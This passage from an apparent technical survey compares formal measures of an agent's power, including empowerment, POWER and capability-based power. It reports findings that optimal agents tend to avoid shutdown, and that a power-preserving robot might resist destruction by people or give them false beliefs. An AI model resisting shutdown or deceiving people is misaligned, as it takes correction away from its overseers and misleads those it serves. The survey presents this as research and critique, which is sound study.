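Csaky also proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by maximising one measure in place of another. If both measures are scaled from 0 to 1 and one is subtracted from the other for every option, the loss is at most the largest difference minus the smallest. If empowerment exceeds usefulness by 0.3 for every option, the most empowering option is also the most useful. But if a display scores 1 for empowerment and 0.1 for usefulness, while a tool scores 0.9 for both, the differences are 0.9 and 0. An agent maximising empowerment then chooses the display and loses 0.8 in usefulness. A measure that is close to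 the right one for most options can therefore still lead to a bad choice.

Defenders of empowerment answer that it is meant for agents that don't yet know their task. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment. They treat empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared, and note that a designer can choose which sensor readings enter the calculation. Wilson and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. This excludes the lamps but makes the measure depend on the agent's preferences, unlike Klyubin and colleagues' version.

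Ji and colleagues support this defence with a proof. In a world with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower limit on how much an agent starting there can gain by adapting to a reward it learns about later. The proof assumes that the unknown rewards don't favour some differences between states over others. Under that assumption, the lamps are as likely to matter as the charger, so counting them in full is reasonable. The paper also shows that without this assumption, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all.

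The result also fails in continuous worlds. An agent that can set a dial to any of a million positions within one millimetre has about 20 bits of control. If the reward changes by one unit per metre, that control can increase the agent's reward by at most a thousandth of a unit.

### What lies beyond the horizon

Empowerment over n steps doesn't reflect anything that takes the agent more than n steps to reach. For example, imagine a robot on a large board divided down the middle by turnstiles that open only to the right. Once the robot is three columns past the turnstiles and away from the walls, its two-step empowerment is the same as before it went through, even though it can never return to the left half of the board.

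A longer horizon creates the opposite problem. Over 14 steps, the robot can reach all 64 cells of the walled board from any starting cell, so its empowerment is 6 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer any cell. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and perceive everything finds no place better than any other. They conclude that empowerment is useful only when the agent's powers are limited, and that choosing suitable limits is an open problem.

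One reply to the objection about short horizons is that local and global structure often go together. In a maze, Klyubin's group found that cells with higher empowerment over a few steps tended to have a shorter average distance to all other cells. Later experiments with a box and with random networks gave similar results, but the relation broke down when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Ji and colleagues define a state's centrality based on how far apart the futures are that an agent can bring about from it, and prove that highly empowered states are central in this sense. They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so that distant outcomes count for less instead of not at all. An agent can still overlook an important outcome that is rare or far enough away.

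### Control without knowledge, and knowledge without control

The environments in which Csaky separates control from knowledge are small enough to check by hand. The draft gives three constructions:

- **Knowledge without control.** The agent sees a random n-bit string at the start, and its actions have no effect. It has no uncertainty about the string, and since every action leads to the same outcome, its empowerment is zero.
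- **Control without knowledge.** The agent never sees the string but can set an unrelated display of m bits. The display has 2ᵐ possible outcomes, so the agent's empowerment is m bits. Its actions and observations are independent of the string and carry no information about it.
- In the last construction, the agent has to predict a quantity that depends on the string. It sets the quantity to zero and remembers only that it did so. Its prediction is always right, but its memory contains nothing about the string.

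The constructions prove that these combinations can occur for strings and displays of any length, not that they are common. In many environments, as in the T-maze, learning about the world also increases an agent's control. But neither accurate prediction nor high empowerment is enough to show that an agent has learned about its surroundings. To test for this, Csaky suggests changing the hidden state and restricting the agent's actions. Without the action that sets the quantity to zero, an agent that had learned a 10-bit string could still predict the quantity, but one that had relied on overwriting the quantity would have to guess.

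## Measures that count the goals an agent can attain

On the wrapping board, a robot that senses only its row and a robot that senses only its column both have 2.32 bits of two-step empowerment, even though only one of them can go to a row of its choice. We can capture such differences by checking whether either robot can do everything the other can, or by listing the goals an agent might have and working out how well it could attain each.

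### Ranking robots without a number

In *On Comparing the Power of Robots* (2006; journal version, *Comparing the Power of Robots*, 2008), O'Kane and LaValle rank robots by what they can learn and do. One robot *dominates* another if it can simulate it. Suppose the first robot's information, meaning what it can conclude from its past actions and observations, is at least as good as the second's. Whatever the second robot does next and then observes, the first must have a policy that eventually makes its own information at least as good as the second's new information.

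Nilles, Pervan and colleagues, in *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation*, apply the theory to microscopic robots and list three rules that follow from it:

- Adding a sensor or actuator never makes a robot weaker.
- Adding equipment whose effects the robot can already simulate doesn't make it stronger.
- If one robot dominates another, it still does after both receive the same extra equipment.

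On the wrapping board, a robot that senses its exact cell dominates one that senses only its row, and a row sensor would add nothing to the first. The row-sensing robot and the column-sensing robot don't dominate each other, because neither can ever find out what the other knows. The ranking is therefore only a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked.

The definition also lets the stronger robot take any number of steps. Suppose two robots both sense their exact cell, but one moves one cell at a time and the other always moves two. The slower robot can copy each double move with two single moves. The faster robot can reach only 16 of the 64 cells, so the slower one dominates it.

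A dominance ranking can reduce the number of robots that must be analyzed separately, because a robot that dominates another can complete every task the other can. O'Kane (2007), in *A Theory for Comparing Robot Systems*, considers robots that have a map of a polygonal room and must find out where in it they are. A robot that can measure its turns and the distance it travels can do this, and so can one with a compass and a contact sensor. O'Kane proves that a robot that can measure its turns and detect contact but has no compass cannot. Together with the dominance relation, these three results determine whether each of 15 robot designs can complete the task.

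### POWER: the best return, averaged over rewards

A measure that ranks every pair of agents has to weigh one ability against another. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this by imagining many reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every state. A *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from state s under the reward function R. Then

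POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The weights on later rewards, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

An agent might have three actions, each leading to a different end state where it stays forever. The end states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward and collect it at every later step, so POWER is the average of the largest of three random numbers, which is 3/4 for every γ. With N end states, POWER would be N/(N + 1), so an agent with no choice would have a POWER of 1/2.

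Empowerment in this world is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Both measures rise with the number of end states, but POWER levels off because an agent that can already choose among many random rewards gains little from one more. With 1,000 end states, empowerment is 9.97 bits and POWER is 0.999.

Turner and colleagues point out other differences between empowerment and POWER. In one of their worlds, empowerment over n steps depends on whether n is even, so it does not converge as n grows, whereas POWER approaches a limit as γ approaches 1. Empowerment over final states can also fail to reflect choices made along the way. Suppose an agent first visits one of two rooms and then stays forever in one of two gardens. The agent makes one choice if each room leads to a different garden, and two if each room leads to both gardens. In both worlds it can be in either of two places at any later time, so its empowerment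 is 1 bit for every horizon. With γ = 1/2 and uniform rewards, POWER is 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second.

Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could use whole trajectories instead, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later did. Empowerment is then 1 bit in the first world and 2 bits in the second. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it uses the same notion of value as the theory of optimal policies.

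### Why optimal agents tend to keep options open

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Describe each long-run behaviour by the share of time it spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours that the agent can reach from its present state, and suppose two conditions hold:

- D contains a copy of D′. That is, exchanging the labels of certain pairs of states turns every behaviour in D′ into one in D.
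- The behaviours in D and D′ share no states with any other long-run behaviour that is uniquely best for some reward function.

By the theorem, if any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reassignments favour ending up in D over D′ as the reverse. If D also contains an additional behaviour that is uniquely best for some reward function, this result no longer holds with D and D′ swapped.

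Suppose going left leads to end state A, while going right leads to a junction from which the agent can reach B or C. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these end states. A gets the highest reward in two of them and B or C gets it in the other four, so going right is the better choice twice as often as going left.

The proof pairs each vote for the left with a different vote for the right. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right optimal. Different reassignments remain different after the swap, so no two votes for the left are paired with the same vote for the right. The remaining votes, in which C has the highest reward, are also for the right.

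If A is the state of being switched off and the world contains 1,000 other lasting states, A gets the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 reassignments. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many such worlds. They make the same argument about the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other lasting states, so most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to avoid immediate death.

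"Most" gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, but an agent's designers don't choose its rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

The theorem is also about where an agent ends up, and the best route there may avoid states with high POWER. Suppose going north leads to a hut where the agent can stay for ever or walk on to a junction with two lasting end states. Going north-east leads straight to the junction. For an agent that hardly discounts the future, the hut has a POWER of 3/4 and the junction 2/3. But going north is optimal only if the hut has a higher reward than both end states, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, going through the hut delays the agent's arrival at the better end state. Turner and colleagues use a world with these figures to show that the optimal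 action doesn't always seek POWER.

### Agents that can't find the best policy

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent always sees the state and follows an optimal policy. By this standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a suboptimal version, which replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually follow.

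In the world with three end states, an agent that has time to evaluate only two of its options and takes the better one has an expected reward of 2/3. An agent that can't tell which action leads where has to pick at random, so its expected reward is 1/2.

Using the suboptimal version can reverse which of two states has more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' worlds, the agent can go left, to a state from which it easily reaches two end states, or right, to a state from which it can reach three. Two of those three each require one particular action out of 10^10,000,000,000, so the agent will almost certainly never find them. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, but for an agent that doesn't know the two rare actions, the right-hand figure falls to 1/2 while the left-hand one stays the same.

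This version also accounts for the lock on the vault with the 300-digit primes, which empowerment does not. But someone has to specify what the agent would do under every reward function, and working that out can be as hard as the agent's own planning.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems on power-seeking beyond optimal agents to procedures that one can direct at different outcomes by changing their parameters. The tendency to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake.

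### Counting goals under a model of the person

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build what a person knows and can work out into the measure from the start. They want an AI system, which they call the robot, to be able to estimate how much power people have. A goal in their sense is a set of acceptable states, such as "the room is clean". The robot doesn't try to guess which goal a person has. For each goal the person might have, it calculates how likely the person would be to attain it:

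1. It models how the person would rate each action. The person has fixed expectations about other people, which reflect social norms, and assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't committed itself not to do.
2. It predicts what the person would do. With some probability they act from habit. Otherwise they tend to choose actions they rate highly, but sometimes make mistakes.
3. It calculates the probability p(g) that this behaviour attains goal g, given what the robot and the other people are actually likely to do.

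The person's power is then

W = log₂ Σ p(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals. If the person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, W is log₂ k.

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own. With ζ = 1, both people have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which gives the second person 0 bits because each of the four goals contributes 1/4.

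The table applies the measures to the world with three end states, each one possible goal. The agents in the middle rows choose only among the options they have evaluated.

| What the agent can work out | Empowerment | POWER with its actual policy | Capability-based power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where all three actions lead | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Where two actions lead, always the same two | 1.58 bits | 0.67 | 1.00 bit |
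| Where two actions lead, a random two each time | 1.58 bits | 0.67 | 0.42 bits |
| Nothing about which action leads where | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1.58 bits |

Empowerment doesn't change in the middle rows because it covers every action the agent could take, including those it has no time to consider. The last row gives subjective empowerment, which is zero because the agent can't tell how its three actions differ. Objective empowerment is still 1.58 bits.

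Capability-based power differs between the two middle rows because it gives more weight to goals the agent attains reliably. An agent that always evaluates the same two options always attains two of the goals and never attains the third. An agent that evaluates two options chosen at random attains each goal with probability 2/3, which gives log₂(3 × 4/9). In the last row, the agent attains each goal with probability 1/3, which gives log₂(3 × 1/9) ≈ −1.58.

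Capability-based power depends on both how much an agent can choose and how predictable its future is. If all three actions led to the same end state, the agent would have no influence, but its capability-based power would be 0 bits because it would attain one goal with certainty. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that an agent has less choice than an agent with no influence.

### The axioms of 2026

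Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive nearly the same formula from axioms. They first replace the probability of attaining a goal with a capability C, which also shrinks with the time the goal takes. Their axioms leave several forms open for C, and they choose the simplest, a discounted probability. The axioms for combining capabilities into one number are more restrictive:

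- The names of the goals don't matter, and a higher capability for any goal increases power. Goals whose capability doesn't change have no effect on a comparison. These requirements, together with continuity, imply that power depends on a sum Σ f(C) over goals.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing, so f(0) is 0.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f curve upwards.
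- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. Only f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant factor, satisfies this as well, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
- If a person plays two unrelated games at once and each goal combines one goal from each, the powers add up. The sum for the combined game is the product of the two separate sums, so power must be the logarithm of the sum.

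The 2026 version also requires every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal. The agent has therefore always attained at least one goal already, so power can't be negative. In the example, "be at the start" becomes a fourth goal. If discounting is negligible, power falls from log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, when the agent can't tell which action leads where. The agents in the table stay in the same order, but zero power now has a different meaning.

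### What a robot would do with this measure

Heitzig and Potham intend the measure as an objective for AI systems that preserve human power. The robot combines the power I of all the people it affects into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where a larger ξ protects the least powerful more. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1 bit, while one with 4 bits and one with none give −0.09 bits. The robot then combines P over future times and possible futures. It favours actions that lead to a high result without always choosing the highest, because the measure probably leaves out some aspects of power that matter.

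In one small example, such a robot must choose how many options to offer a person who often picks the wrong one. If the person is e^β times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options offered | Chance of choosing the intended one | Capability-based power | Number of options in bits |
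|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 |

The last column shows the person's empowerment if every option works. A robot that maximised this number would offer as many options as it could.

In another example, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. With a discount of 1% per step, asking once is best. It raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

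Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped people attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, including its model of human behaviour, which could be inaccurate in ways that make people seem more powerful than they are.

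### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Capability-based power and empowerment measure different things, though both are in bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person with one goal per outcome and ζ = 1, capability-based power is at least as large as empowerment. For example, an actuator that reverses a left-or-right command one time in ten gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of capability-based power and 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the person makes mistakes, empowerment can be larger.

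Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two through *goal revelation*. Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals and pursues it for a fixed number of steps. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory that an observer sees. The chain is

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Each inequality has its own reason:

1. If no trajectory attains two goals, the observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they attained. When the person attains their goal with average probability c, the guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then implies that the trajectory reveals at least log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1) bits, where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. Below c = 1/N, the floor is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a safe value of c from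 capability-based power I as 2^I/N.
2. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. The trajectory therefore reveals no more about the goal than the directed information from actions to trajectory.
3. Empowerment is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, and the person's behaviour is one such way.

For the erring actuator, c is 0.9 and the floor is 0.53 bits, which equals the empowerment, so all four quantities are equal. They can differ in the world with three end states. In the next table, ζ = 1 and empowerment is calculated from the actions' actual outcomes.

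| What the person can work out | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where all three actions lead | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Where a random two lead | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Nothing about which action leads where | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The person in the last row picks an action at random. The action fully determines the outcome, so the directed information is 1.58 bits, but none of it relates to the person's goal.

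### High scores without attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample to each way of reversing the chain. In the first, a person in a hub with four rooms wants to enter a particular room. An assistant can unlock either the rooms or a board of seven switches, for three steps. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms, they can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps or keep waiting, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits.

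An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment unlocks the board, and the person can't attain any of the four goals. If it unlocks the rooms instead, the person can attain all four, and the trajectory carries the full 2 bits of information about which one they wanted.

The second counterexample concerns goal revelation. A person has two possible goals and an interface with a button for each. The interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the outcome. If someone swaps the buttons without telling the person, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0 because it depends on whether the person attained their own goal.

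A person's behaviour can also reveal little about their goal. If 100 different goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, a trajectory gives at most 1 bit of information about the goal, however reliably the person attains it.

To compare the measures in worlds not designed as counterexamples, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. The person had one goal per outcome and always chose the action most likely to attain it. The chain held in every state. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits.

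The researchers then grouped the states into 1,000 worlds of 50 and checked which state each measure ranked highest in each world. Empowerment and goal revelation chose the same state in 58% of worlds, and goal revelation and the floor in 42%. The disagreements were usually small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement is more likely in these worlds because every outcome is a goal and no buttons are swapped. Adding irrelevant switches or a scrambled interface could remove the agreement.

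For goals that can overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound from two figures that can be estimated from records of real interactions: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the N goals an average trajectory satisfies, intended or not. Suppose people attain their goal 80% of the time, and an average trajectory satisfies 2 of 10 goals. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 20% of the time. The KL divergence between coins with these two probabilities is 1.2 bits, so trajectories carry at least 1.2 bits of information about the goals people pursue.

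This figure could help show whether the users of an AI system are gradually losing control, but only alongside the success rate. If people satisfied two other goals but never attained their own, the formula would still give 0.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system to raise the figure, because doing so would corrupt the measurement.

### What one has to choose in advance

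All these measures depend on choices that the agent and its world don't settle.

| Measure | Choices about goals | Choices about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Which information matters, and which positions are better | Its sensors and actuators |
| Empowerment | None, except which outcomes to distinguish | Its actions, horizon and information |
| POWER | The probability of each reward function, and the discount rate | None for the optimal version; otherwise its policy for each reward function |
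| Capability-based power | The list of goals, the discount rate and ζ | A model of how it would pursue each goal |
| Goal revelation | The list of goals and the probability of each | Its actual or modelled behaviour for each goal, and the length of time |

The choice of rewards can reverse a ranking of states by POWER. If only a dead end has any reward, an agent already there has the highest POWER possible. Averaging over uniform, independent rewards avoids favouring particular states, but it also treats every state as equally likely to matter.

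A list of goals raises the same problem. Suppose the list for the world with three end states describes A in eight slightly different ways, and B and C in one way each. A person who can reach only A then has 3 bits of capability-based power, while a person who can choose between B and C has 1 bit. The axiom that the names of goals don't matter can't prevent this, because the eight descriptions still count as eight goals. The problem is more serious when the robot chooses the goals, because a robot that maximises capability-based power can exploit that choice, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn.
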